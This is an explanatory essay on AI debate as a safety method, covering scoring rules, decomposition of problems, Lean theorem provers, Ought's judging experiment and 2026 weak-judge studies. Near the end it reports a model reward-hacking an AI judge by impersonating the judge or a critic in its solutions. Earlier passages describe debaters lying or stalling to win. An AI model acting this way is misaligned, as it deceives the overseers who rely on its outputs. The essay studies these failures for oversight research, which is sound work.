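Abram Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, tried to justify debate without assuming that good answers have checkable trees. He begins with Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would be terrible by our own values, someone could explain to us why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater, and adds that every bad argument has one too. So if an AI system gives a misleading reason to reject a good plan, another system can explain what is wrong with that reason.

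In Demski's version, the judge scores each contribution as it arrives. A debater gets 1 point for what looks like a decisive reply, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no points. Suppose someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found, and the first system suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office. The second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues avoid sugar, so it gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second system concedes, and both finish on −1.

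The larger penalty is meant to discourage lying. Suppose the debate has probability p of ending after each turn, and an opponent who gets another turn always refutes a lie. With a penalty of 1, a debater who tells a convincing lie scores 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average, and so gains by lying. With a penalty of 2, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative if p is below one half.

Demski also doubted that the comparison with PSPACE fits human judges. In the prime-counting debate, the judge has to accept Alice's counts for huge ranges unless Bob challenges them. Demski would rather have the judge assess every claim on its merits, and use later turns to correct the judge's mistakes. For example, a judge who should be checking the length of a delivery route might approve any route that an AI system describes as "peaceful". A second system can point out the trick, and the judge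 can go back to checking distances. On this view, debate may only reach problems in NP, because the extra turns protect the judge from mistakes without extending what the judge can check.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied by separating two hypotheses. The strong one is that a person can find a suitable decomposition for any question they cannot answer directly. The weak one is that every correct answer has a suitable tree, and that a person could verify each step if shown it. Shah argued that debate needs only the weak hypothesis and debaters who can find the tree.

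Shah then argued that Demski had assumed such a tree after all. The tree starts with an answer, followed by the best objection to it, then the best reply to that objection, and so on until nobody has an objection left. Demski objected that the judge can't verify that an objection is the best one. Shah answered that the judge could trust this if the debaters were playing optimally, since they would have used a better objection if one existed.

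Demski's other counterexample was a question about what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. Suppose he had fish, but no evidence of it survives. Then "fish" is correct, but no debate tree can establish it. Shah agreed that debate would not produce that answer, and said that the best answer is that nobody can tell. If an opponent disagrees, the honest debater can challenge them to give a better answer. But treating "nobody can tell" as the best answer changes what "correct" means, and Shah eventually accepted that Demski's assumptions do not seem to imply the weak hypothesis.

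If every honest argument also has a false but convincing reply, a system that exposes a lie risks losing 2 points to another lie. If it would lose this way more than half the time, it does better to concede, so the first system can lie unchallenged. Shah argued that no scoring rule could make honesty the only stable strategy in this situation, because the judge would react the same way to honest and dishonest arguments. Demski acknowledged that the benefit of the unequal scores depends on odd assumptions "under which debate looks pretty doomed overall".

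They also discussed a debater who refuses to point to any particular mistake. The first debater argues that 2 + 2 = 4 and gives its steps. The second replies that 2 + 2 must be 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. If asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the second debater can appeal to 2 + 4 = 7, and continue like this until the debate runs out of time. Ideal Debate prevents this because the second debater has to choose a statement from the first debater's list, and the first debater has to stop somewhere. Demski's looser game has no such rule.

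Debate may not need a complete tree for every correct answer, but it does need some good arguments that hold up against every reply. One way to make an argument hold up is to end it in a leaf that the judge can verify. Demski still hoped that convincing lies, though they exist, are harder to find than honest replies, so that a system might settle into honesty during training, but acknowledged that it would be difficult to gain confidence in this.

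## Who finds the decomposition, and what makes it good

The first debater in Ideal Debate can search through every possible explanation and pick the best. People and real AI systems have to find a good explanation among many bad ones. How hard this is depends on what makes an explanation good, and on whether whoever is looking for it already knows the answer.

### Short answers hide long work

A chess player could spend an hour thinking about the position in general, or an hour working out whether to move the bishop to e5. Both make progress, but only the second feels like solving a sub-problem. Harth thinks the difference is the length of the result. An hour of general thought produces ideas about many different moves, too many to summarise briefly. An hour on the bishop might produce only "Be5 is terrible", which the player can use without remembering the reasons.

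By this test, a good sub-problem has a short answer, counting only the part of the answer that matters for the whole problem. Harth calls this hiding complexity and measures a decomposition by how much complexity it hides.

Harth's main example is a company that needs a program of 900,000 lines. An amateur can write about 50 correct lines an hour, so the job should take 18,000 hours, and 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks. Harth thinks this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because every line becomes harder to write as the program grows, with more connections to keep track of and more ways to break something.

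Now suppose the program divides into three parts of 300,000 lines, connected by interfaces, which are short descriptions of what one part provides to another. Each team writes its own part and only has to read the interfaces to the other two. This is only slightly harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program, so the whole program takes little more work than three separate ones. Harth admits that real programs seldom divide this neatly, and that finding a way to divide them is part of the work.

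In a debate tree, a statement is like a software interface, and everything below it is like another team's code. A reader can judge whether the statement supports the claim above it without looking at what lies below.

A commenter on Harth's post gave a counterexample. XOR compares two strings of 0s and 1s and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so 1100 XOR 1010 is 0110. Suppose the problem is to find XOR(f(a), f(b)), where f(a) and f(b) are very long strings. The natural approach is to compute f(a) and f(b), then combine them. Both sub-problems have long answers, yet combining them is easy because each digit of the result depends on only one digit from each string.

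Harth replied that the final answer is equally long in this case, and that the problem could also be divided so that one sub-problem produces the first half of the final string and the other produces the second half. Each answer would then be half as long. But if finding half of f(a) requires computing all of it, each sub-problem requires computing both strings, which doubles the work.

The commenter preferred to judge a decomposition by the total work needed to solve the problem that way, including writing out the sub-problems and any work they repeat. This seems a better test. Short answers usually reduce the total work, but in the XOR example they could increase it. Harth acknowledged that the original test might not be quite right.

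### One proof, two trees

Harth uses a textbook exercise in linear algebra to show how a debate can hide complexity. The exercise is to prove that no operator T on seven-dimensional real space makes T² + T + I nilpotent. A vector here is a list of seven real numbers, and an operator is a linear map that takes a vector and returns a vector. T² means applying T twice, and I leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero.

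To prove the claim, we only need one vector that never becomes zero, however many times we apply T² + T + I. We can use the theorem that every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector v that the operator multiplies by a real number λ, called the eigenvalue. If T multiplies v by λ, then T² + T + I multiplies it by λ² + λ + 1, which is always positive because it equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. Repeatedly multiplying v by a positive number never gives zero, so T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

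Harth first writes the proof as seven claims in a row:

| Claim | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|
| 1. T has a nonzero eigenvector v with a real eigenvalue λ. | Where to look up the theorem, but not why it is true |
| 2. (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v | What operators and eigenvectors are |
| 3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ | School algebra |
| 4. Let α = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Then α > 0. | School algebra |
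| 5. Claims 2 to 4 imply that (T² + T + I)v = αv. | How to substitute one expression for another |
| 6. Claim 5 implies that (T² + T + I)ᵏv = αᵏv for every k. | Little more than school algebra |
| 7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent. | What "nilpotent" means |

Harth's version of claims 5 and 6 adds that the resulting vectors are greater than 0, but vectors in seven dimensions are not positive or negative. The proof only needs them to be nonzero, which follows from claims 1 and 4.

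If the second debater points to claim 3, a judge who has never heard of vectors can settle a debate about seven-dimensional space by multiplying out a bracket. But Harth thinks a different tree is better:

- (1) T has a nonzero eigenvector v with a real eigenvalue λ.
- (2) There is a positive number α for which (T² + T + I)v = αv.
- (3) Implication: (1) and (2) imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

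The old claims 2 to 5 become the explanation of (2), and the old claim 6 becomes part of the explanation of (3). Harth stops there, but the explanation of (3) also needs its own implication statement. To verify that statement, the judge has to know what "nilpotent" means and see that αᵏv is never zero.

With that addition, both trees have seven leaves, and most of the leaves are the same. The second version is better because the judge has less to consider at once. In the first version, a judge verifying claim 7 has to consider six earlier claims. In the second, the judge can verify the step to "not nilpotent" knowing only that α is positive and that T² + T + I multiplies v by α. How to construct α matters only if the second debater challenges (2), and then the judge can ignore nilpotent operators.

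The number seven matters only because it is odd. In two dimensions the claim is false. If T rotates the plane by 120 degrees, then v, Tv and T²v point in three evenly spaced directions and add up to zero, so T² + T + I turns every vector into zero immediately. Someone checking the proof needs the odd dimension only for claim 1, but to find the proof they would have to realise that oddness is what matters, and they might first waste time on what is special about seven.

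### Explaining an answer and finding one

Harth compares the first debater to a professor choosing the clearest way to show a result, and a person in HCH to a student still looking for the answer. For 987 × 123, the professor and the student would probably choose the same sub-claims. But a student who doesn't know Euclid's proof probably wouldn't think to ask whether every finite list of primes leaves one out, and the tree for the primes begins with that question.

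A toy example shows how the student can fail even when there is an easy explanation. Suppose a correct answer has n possible explanations, each with one sub-claim and one implication statement. Both have difficulty 1 in one explanation and 10¹⁰⁰ in all the others. The student can look at 100 explanations chosen at random, and succeeds if the difficulties in any one of them add up to at most 100. (The earlier scale was different and put a person's limit at 1.) If n is a million, the student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

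Harth thinks HCH would be almost the same as Ideal Debate if everyone in the HCH tree could ask an oracle for the best sub-questions, though not for the answers. Harth therefore describes debate as roughly HCH plus a "decomposition oracle". Without the oracle, people in HCH might still prove a theorem. The record of their work would also be a debate tree, but a much larger and less elegant one.

In both Ideal Debate and HCH, one person has to do some of the work in their head. The judge in Ideal Debate has to verify the last statement, and a person in HCH has to solve a problem given the answers to slightly easier ones. Harth suggests asking how quickly this work gets harder as the original problems get harder.

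A commenter pointed out that HCH could be its own oracle by trying every possible decomposition. Harth agreed but considered this brute force, which a trained model cannot imitate for the same reason it could not imitate an endless tree playing perfect chess.

### What one person can do in an hour

Harth doubts that HCH could solve very hard problems without the oracle. To explain why, Harth compares someone who has an hour at the top of an HCH tree with someone who works alone but can think about the problem for a hundred years.

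The person working alone also breaks the problem into pieces. People who work out 12 × 17 in their heads often compute 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. On harder problems, people solve one sub-problem and use what they learn to choose the next. In a hundred years, a person can do this millions of times. The person in HCH gets complete answers immediately, but has time for only a few rounds of asking and solving. Harth calls this the alternating problem.

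How much of a handicap this is depends on how much each answer helps. Perhaps each answer takes the person a fixed fraction c of the way to the solution. In that case 1/c questions would always be enough, however hard the problem. Harth rejects this with three examples:

- To write 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di, it is nearly enough to ask how to make the denominator real.
- In the exercise about T² + T + I, finding out what "nilpotent" means is a small step.
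- Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It was unsolved when Harth wrote, and looking up a known result about the gaps between primes would hardly have helped.

Harth finds it more plausible that each answer adds a fixed fraction of the person's progress so far, because people ask better questions as they understand more. For example, a chess player who has studied several lines might notice that most of them fail because of the same enemy bishop, and then ask how to deal with it. Let f(t) be the progress after t questions, with f(0) = 1. Then

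f(t) = f(t − 1) + c · f(t − 1) = (1 + c)ᵗ

Suppose that c is 0.5 and an hour allows 20 questions. The person in HCH reaches 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Suppose the person working alone gains only a thousandth as much from each question, because they have to find the answers themselves. They need about 16,200 questions to get equally far. At ten seconds per question, this takes 45 hours, and they still have almost a hundred years left. The person in HCH has to stop after an hour, and better assistants would not help, because their answers are already perfect in this model.

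These numbers are invented, and Harth has no measurements of c. Harth notes that real progress comes in jumps. The argument depends mainly on whether finding good questions requires the answers to earlier ones. If it doesn't, the person in HCH could ask an assistant for the best way to think about the problem. Harth's experience suggests that it does, since several early drafts of the sequence answered questions that turned out to be unhelpful, and Harth discovered this only by writing them.

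Another difficulty, which Harth calls the translation problem, is that people in the tree can communicate only through text or a similar format. A group of assistants might spend 1,000 hours on a question, but the person who asked sees only their reply. If a skill takes many examples to learn, the assistants cannot pass it on in a message. They might also discover something that matters for the overall problem but leave it out because it has little to do with their question. For example, Harth believes the idea of Ideal Debate started as a footnote, so someone could easily have left it out of a summary.

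The two problems also make each other worse. A person who wants help choosing the next question has to write down everything they have understood so far, so the task is no longer small or independent. Harth considered a stronger form of HCH, in which people can talk to the same assistants repeatedly and refer them to each other. This would help with missing context, but Harth did not expect it to solve much else.

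Debate avoids the alternating problem because the first debater can start with the best sub-claims. The judge still has to learn unfamiliar ideas from text, but Harth thinks understanding arguments takes only a limited set of skills, whereas finding them may not. Harth gave debate about an 80% chance of not failing for fundamental reasons, though this includes cases where practical problems stop it first. Harth's estimate for Ideal Debate itself was about 60%.

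### A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ people

Rohin Shah was not convinced that we should rule out brute force. Iterated amplification is meant to approximate a huge tree, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people. If each person consults two others, the tree needs 100 levels. Each round of training adds a level, so 99 rounds would be enough if training were perfect, and Shah guessed that imperfect training might need 100 times as many. Shah expected that even a tree of a billion people would not reason much like an individual, and that methods closer to brute force would become feasible.

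In the toy example, a million people could each try one explanation, and one of them would find the easy one. A trained model has to find it without a million people. It may be able to, but only if good decompositions have something in common that a model can learn. Neither Harth nor Shah had evidence from a trained system about whether they usually do.

Harth was 85% confident that Ought would not manage to show a group of people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook when each person was new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the sequence, Harth would have been 50 to 60% confident. Ought published no such demonstration, and its experiments in which people judged claims from parts of a tree were less ambitious. It later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models.

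The prediction was right, but this is only weak evidence against iterated amplification. Shah had not expected a small group of people to solve such exercises without extra tricks, even if the method works. Shah thought Ought had not expected this either, because Ought had talked from early on about larger trees and automating some of the decomposition.

### Programs that split theorems into lemmas

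Since then, language models have become good at finding decompositions in formal mathematics. Many of these systems use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof can contain the word "sorry" in place of any missing part. If a theorem's proof relies on three lemmas, or smaller results, the computer can check that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved them. In a debate tree, this would mean the judge has verified the implication statement but the other sub-claims still need explanations.

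In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used such sketches to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, wrote the sketches, and a much smaller model tried to prove each lemma using the earlier ones as premises. The researchers then collected problems that the small model could not solve whole but whose lemmas it had all proved. They trained a larger model on hundreds of these proofs, together with the reasoning behind their sketches.

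At first, the larger model often ignored the lemmas in its own plan. Ren and colleagues penalised it for this early in training, and its accuracy improved, especially on theorems that need many steps.

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can also divide the lemmas. A specialised prover first tries the theorem up to four times. If it fails, a general-purpose model writes a proof in words and turns it into a Lean sketch. The prover then tries each lemma. If it cannot prove one, the general model judges whether the lemma is true. If the lemma seems false, the system revises the sketch. Otherwise, the general model tries to write a short proof, and if this fails too, the system divides the lemma in the same way, up to five levels deep.

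One example is a problem from a 2002 American school competition. If n is a positive whole number and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, show that n must be 42. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model had failed after more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert solved it with one level of lemmas, which included these three:

- The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
- 42n divides 41n + 42.
- If 41n + 42 = k × 42n for some whole number k, then k = 1.

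So 41n + 42 = 42n, and n is 42. The second lemma needed dozens of lines of Lean, many of them to convert between fractions and whole numbers. The main proof uses only the lemma's one-line result, so the lemma does very well on Harth's test.

The table gives results on two collections of problems. The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems, mostly from school competitions. PutnamBench has problems from the Putnam, a university competition. The size of PutnamBench varies because its maintainers have updated it.

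| System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, largest model | 88.9% | 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, correcting its own errors | 92.6% | 86 of 644 |
| Hilbert, using Goedel-Prover-V2 and gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | 88 of 660 |
| Hilbert, using Goedel-Prover-V2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 462 of 660 |

The last three rows use the same specialised prover. When a weaker general model, gpt-oss-120b, chose the lemmas, Hilbert did about as well as the prover alone. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved more than five times as many Putnam problems. Dividing problems apparently doesn't help much without a model that can find good divisions. The comparison is imperfect because the general model also proves some lemmas itself, and Hilbert used far more computation with Gemini.

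Varambally and colleagues also tested how many levels of decomposition Hilbert needs. The prover alone solved 75% of the miniF2F problems with four attempts per problem and 92.2% with 8,192. The full system solved 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three. Much of the improvement over 75% is therefore possible without decomposition, by giving the prover many more attempts.

By 2026, developers were giving models explicit advice on how to divide a theorem. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system for proving properties of computer programs, suggests four strategies. The model can follow the structure of the claim, for example by proving the two halves of "P and Q" separately. It can also use induction, split the proof into cases, or prove A = D by proving A = B, B = C and C = D.

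*Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) gives instructions to state each lemma with all the assumptions it needs and to make the final step "as trivial as possible". This is also good advice for a first debater, who can lose even with easy sub-claims if the implication statement is too hard. As a further safeguard, the system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reassembles the proved pieces and accepts them only if the whole theorem passes the check.

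A system can also change its decomposition as it works. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes one that revises its plan when it gets stuck. Its plan for proving a theorem of Burnside's in group theory grew from 6 statements to 12, then 21, then 32. In one case, the system had proved a weaker statement than the plan required. One lemma lacked an assumption and was false as written, and several others were too hard to prove in one piece.

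Harth thought HCH would not have enough time for this alternation between asking and solving, but MerLean-Prover can continue for hours. Each call to a model handles one small task, and the written plan carries the results from one call to the next. The translation problem therefore seems less serious in formal mathematics, perhaps because a lemma in Lean states exactly what was proved and under which assumptions.

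In May 2026, MerLean-Prover proved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, including one that it finished 40 minutes past the four-hour limit. The best earlier open-source system had proved 8. MerLean-Prover also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

A weaker model can find decompositions, but they may be longer. On one theorem, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 needed three statements and 16 minutes, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 needed nine statements and more than four and a half hours. Haiku cost almost twice as much in total, although its price per token was one-fifteenth of Opus's. Opus sometimes produced poor decompositions too. In eight runs on another theorem, its final plans had 16 statements on average, but a separate trial run ended with 58 and took 17 hours.

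A system may not need a separate procedure for dividing theorems. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) had a model write a whole proof, read the error messages from Lean, and try again. In tests on 100 Putnam problems, this feedback helped most. A memory of earlier attempts came second, and tools for searching the mathematical library helped less. The model could still divide a problem by leaving gaps in a proof and filling them in later, but no program required it to.

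Aleph Prover led the PutnamBench leaderboard when Requena and colleagues were writing. Its developers had not published a detailed description of how it works, so its success is not clear evidence for either approach.

These results show that AI systems can find useful decompositions of hard mathematical problems, often after several failed attempts. They are less informative about debate on other subjects, because Lean checks every leaf automatically and quickly detects failed proofs. Questions about economic policy have no equivalent check, so developers would have to rely on people to judge the sub-claims. The systems also look for lemmas that a prover can handle, which may not be easy for a person.

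## What happened when judges saw only part of a tree

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment on whether a group of people can evaluate a claim by judging its sub-claims when each person sees only a small part of the argument.

### One step per judge

An expert working for Ought read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built an argument for the claim, using sub-claims and short quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

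Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, a layer of sub-claims came between the root claim and the quotations, which made about four steps per tree.

A judge of a depth-2 tree saw only one step. Some judges had to assume that all the sub-claims were true and estimate how likely this made the root claim. Others saw one sub-claim and estimated how likely it was, given its quotations. Both tasks amount to judging an implication statement. Judges didn't need to check the quotations, because the experts had copied them from the review.

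Ought analysed 49 trees, 25 of them for false claims, and collected 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step, and a step passed if their combined estimate was above a threshold. The group accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. This differs from Ideal Debate, where a critic picks one path and nobody judges the rest of the tree.

### Results at three depths

Judges who saw only the root claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both kinds, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

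| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so they seem to include two trees that Ought left out of the rest of its analysis.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. After seeing the data, it searched separately at each depth for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The judges at depth 0 were guessing, but the search still raised their accuracy to 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Some of the improvement at the other depths may also come from the search.

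Depth 2 did slightly better than depth 1, by one true claim and one false claim. Ought did not regard this as evidence that the second level helps. Some judges at depth 2 also had more to read, up to 400 characters of sub-claims compared with 200 characters of supporting quotations at depth 1.

The results depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates. The best settings at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave, and passed a step if this was above 23%, so one sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. This worked fairly well because most judges were too trusting, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. Accuracy fell to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 0.55, the same as at depth 0, with the median and a threshold of 75%.

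The judges detected some real differences between the trees for true and false claims. Nine of the trees for false claims contained a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims. But the experts had chosen claims that suited a depth-2 tree, so the method might do worse on claims from another source.

### A quotation without its review

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the group accepted at these settings, although the precision it reports implies eight. In eight of the nine trees, judges didn't notice that important evidence was missing. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight of the nine mistakes.

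One of these claims was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations from the review:

- "activists are rich kids angry at their parents"
- "becomes a movie about slumming brats"

A judge who sees only these words will probably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the rest of the review makes this fairly clear. It mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate.

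The other expert had read the whole review but could answer only with quotations, up to 200 characters. A full review might run to 5,000 characters, with the relevant hints scattered through it. In cases like this, according to Ought, the claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The missing context therefore has to shift the odds from at least 3 to 2 in favour to at least 9 to 1 against, a factor of at least 13.5. A rebuttal in the expert's own words, such as "these 'kids' are adults, and one has finished college", might have been enough, but the rules did not allow one.

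Harth counts the context that gives a claim its meaning as part of the statement. By that standard, Ought's judges never received the full statement, because "kids" means something different in the review than it seems to mean in the quotation. More context would have helped, but giving every judge the whole review would have defeated the experiment's purpose.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of its artistic treatment of history. The flaw was in the implication statement, since the sub-claims did not connect the excitement to the politics. The critic could not point this out, because no quotation could show that the connection was missing.

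The group also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. In six of the 12, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, one review describes a woman's bad days in detail, including an old racist at the nursing home where she works and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Only the paragraph as a whole suggests that the reviewer likes the film. UK AISI raises a related problem for debate in general, which is that people may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples.

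### How errors add up

Even with perfect trees, the every-step rule would reject many true claims. Suppose judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A sound four-step tree then passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The table extends this to longer trees. Its third column assumes that one step is flawed and that judges pass it half the time.

| Steps | Sound tree passes | Tree with one flawed step passes | Pass rate per sound step needed for 90% of sound trees to pass |
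|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 36% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 35% | 19% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 7% | 99.5% |

A sound tree is 1.8 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, regardless of the number of steps. Adding steps makes the group accept fewer claims, both sound and flawed, but does not make an accepted claim more trustworthy. Splitting a step into smaller ones therefore helps only if people judge the smaller steps more accurately. For example, if a tree grows from four steps to eight, judges have to pass about 95% of sound steps, up from 90%, to keep accepting 66% of sound trees.

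Mistakes are unlikely to be completely independent, since the same confusing phrase may appear in several steps, or the same careless person may judge more than one. The share of sound four-step trees that pass could be anywhere from 60%, if no two mistakes happen in the same tree, to 90%, if all the mistakes happen in the same trees. The 66% figure is closer to the low end.

This kind of accumulation probably does not explain most of Ought's wrong rejections. The group rejected 16 of 25 true claims at depth 1, where trees have only one step and nothing can accumulate. It rejected 14 of 24 at depth 2, though with different settings.

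In Ideal Debate, the judge checks only one step, so an honest first debater with the four-step tree wins 90% of the time if the second debater cannot predict the judge's mistakes. But a second debater who knows exactly which steps this judge would reject will pick one of them whenever there is one, and the honest debater again wins only 66% of the time.

Some claims don't need every sub-claim to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows other rules for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote over the published studies on a question. Suppose five studies all support a claim, and a judge reads each one correctly 90% of the time. A majority vote gives the right verdict 99% of the time, while requiring all five to pass gives it only 59% of the time. But a majority vote would be wrong for the proof that there are infinitely many primes, where one false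 step makes the argument invalid.

### Summaries and sub-questions

Some of the same problems appeared when language models carried out the steps in the tree. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Books of several hundred thousand words needed three levels below the final summary.

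People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. At the bottom of the tree they worked from a passage of the book, and higher up they worked from a set of shorter summaries, so nobody had to read the whole thing. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The final summaries were usually sensible, but only about 5% of them matched the quality of summaries written by people who had read the book. They often left out important details or missed the wider context. In its best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir, one version of the model, trained only to imitate human summaries, wrote "He introduces Laura" and in the next sentence said that she has aggressive breast cancer. The summary never explains who she is, so a detail that may have mattered in its own passage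 makes no sense several levels up.

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by showing the model its summaries of earlier parts of the book. They also noticed that inputs higher in the tree were less like the model's training data, because the model was working from its own earlier output. The tree made some mistakes easier to trace, since a person could follow an isolated fact down to the original text. However, this was a tree of tasks, and no critic checked it for false statements.

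Two years later, researchers at Anthropic used sub-questions for a different purpose. A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether breaking up the question would make the written reasoning more faithful to how the model reached its answer. One of their questions was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. A model can count the members of each band separately, then compare the numbers.

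One study compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model either reasoned freely, wrote sub-questions and answered them all in one text, or answered each sub-question in a separate session without seeing the original question.

| | Free reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changes after someone inserts a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
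| Change in accuracy when the prompt favours a wrong answer | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

A model that relies on its written reasoning should change its answer more often when someone alters that reasoning. By this measure, the separate sessions worked best. They also protected the model from misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, because most sub-questions did not contain the hint. However, they were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than free reasoning.

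In a debate tree, the higher sensitivity means that a person who checks the sub-answers learns more about where the final answer came from, but a wrong sub-answer is also more likely to make the final answer wrong. As with the "kids" in the film review, a session given less context can be misled by the original question in fewer ways but also has less information to work with.

Later research on debate mostly moved away from trees. In a progress report, Anthropic (2023) described debates in which the judge reads a single transcript and evaluates the entire argument rather than one crux. The researchers expected this to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would become extremely resource-intensive to settle, and others perhaps impossible.

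### Weak judges and stronger debaters in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether debate helps a weak judge assess a stronger AI model. The three described here used rounds of critique. In these three, no debater broke a claim into sub-claims and then explained one of those further, so they test the value of a critic more than that of a tree.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued.

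The judge's score was its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
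| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the first figure fell to 7.3 points because the unaided judge did better. Where debate helped, it made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic in these pairings was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. With gpt-oss, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those from debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a judge would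 gain little from a critic that knows no more than the judge does.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later round of arguments changed few verdicts and made no measurable difference to the scores. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can turn a vague judgment into smaller claims that are easier to check, but say their results do not establish this.

Those experiments tested finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model trained this way may learn to fool the judge, which is a form of reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite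 as a fixed judge.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. When the same model also played the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain is small and probably matters less than accuracy staying near its peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

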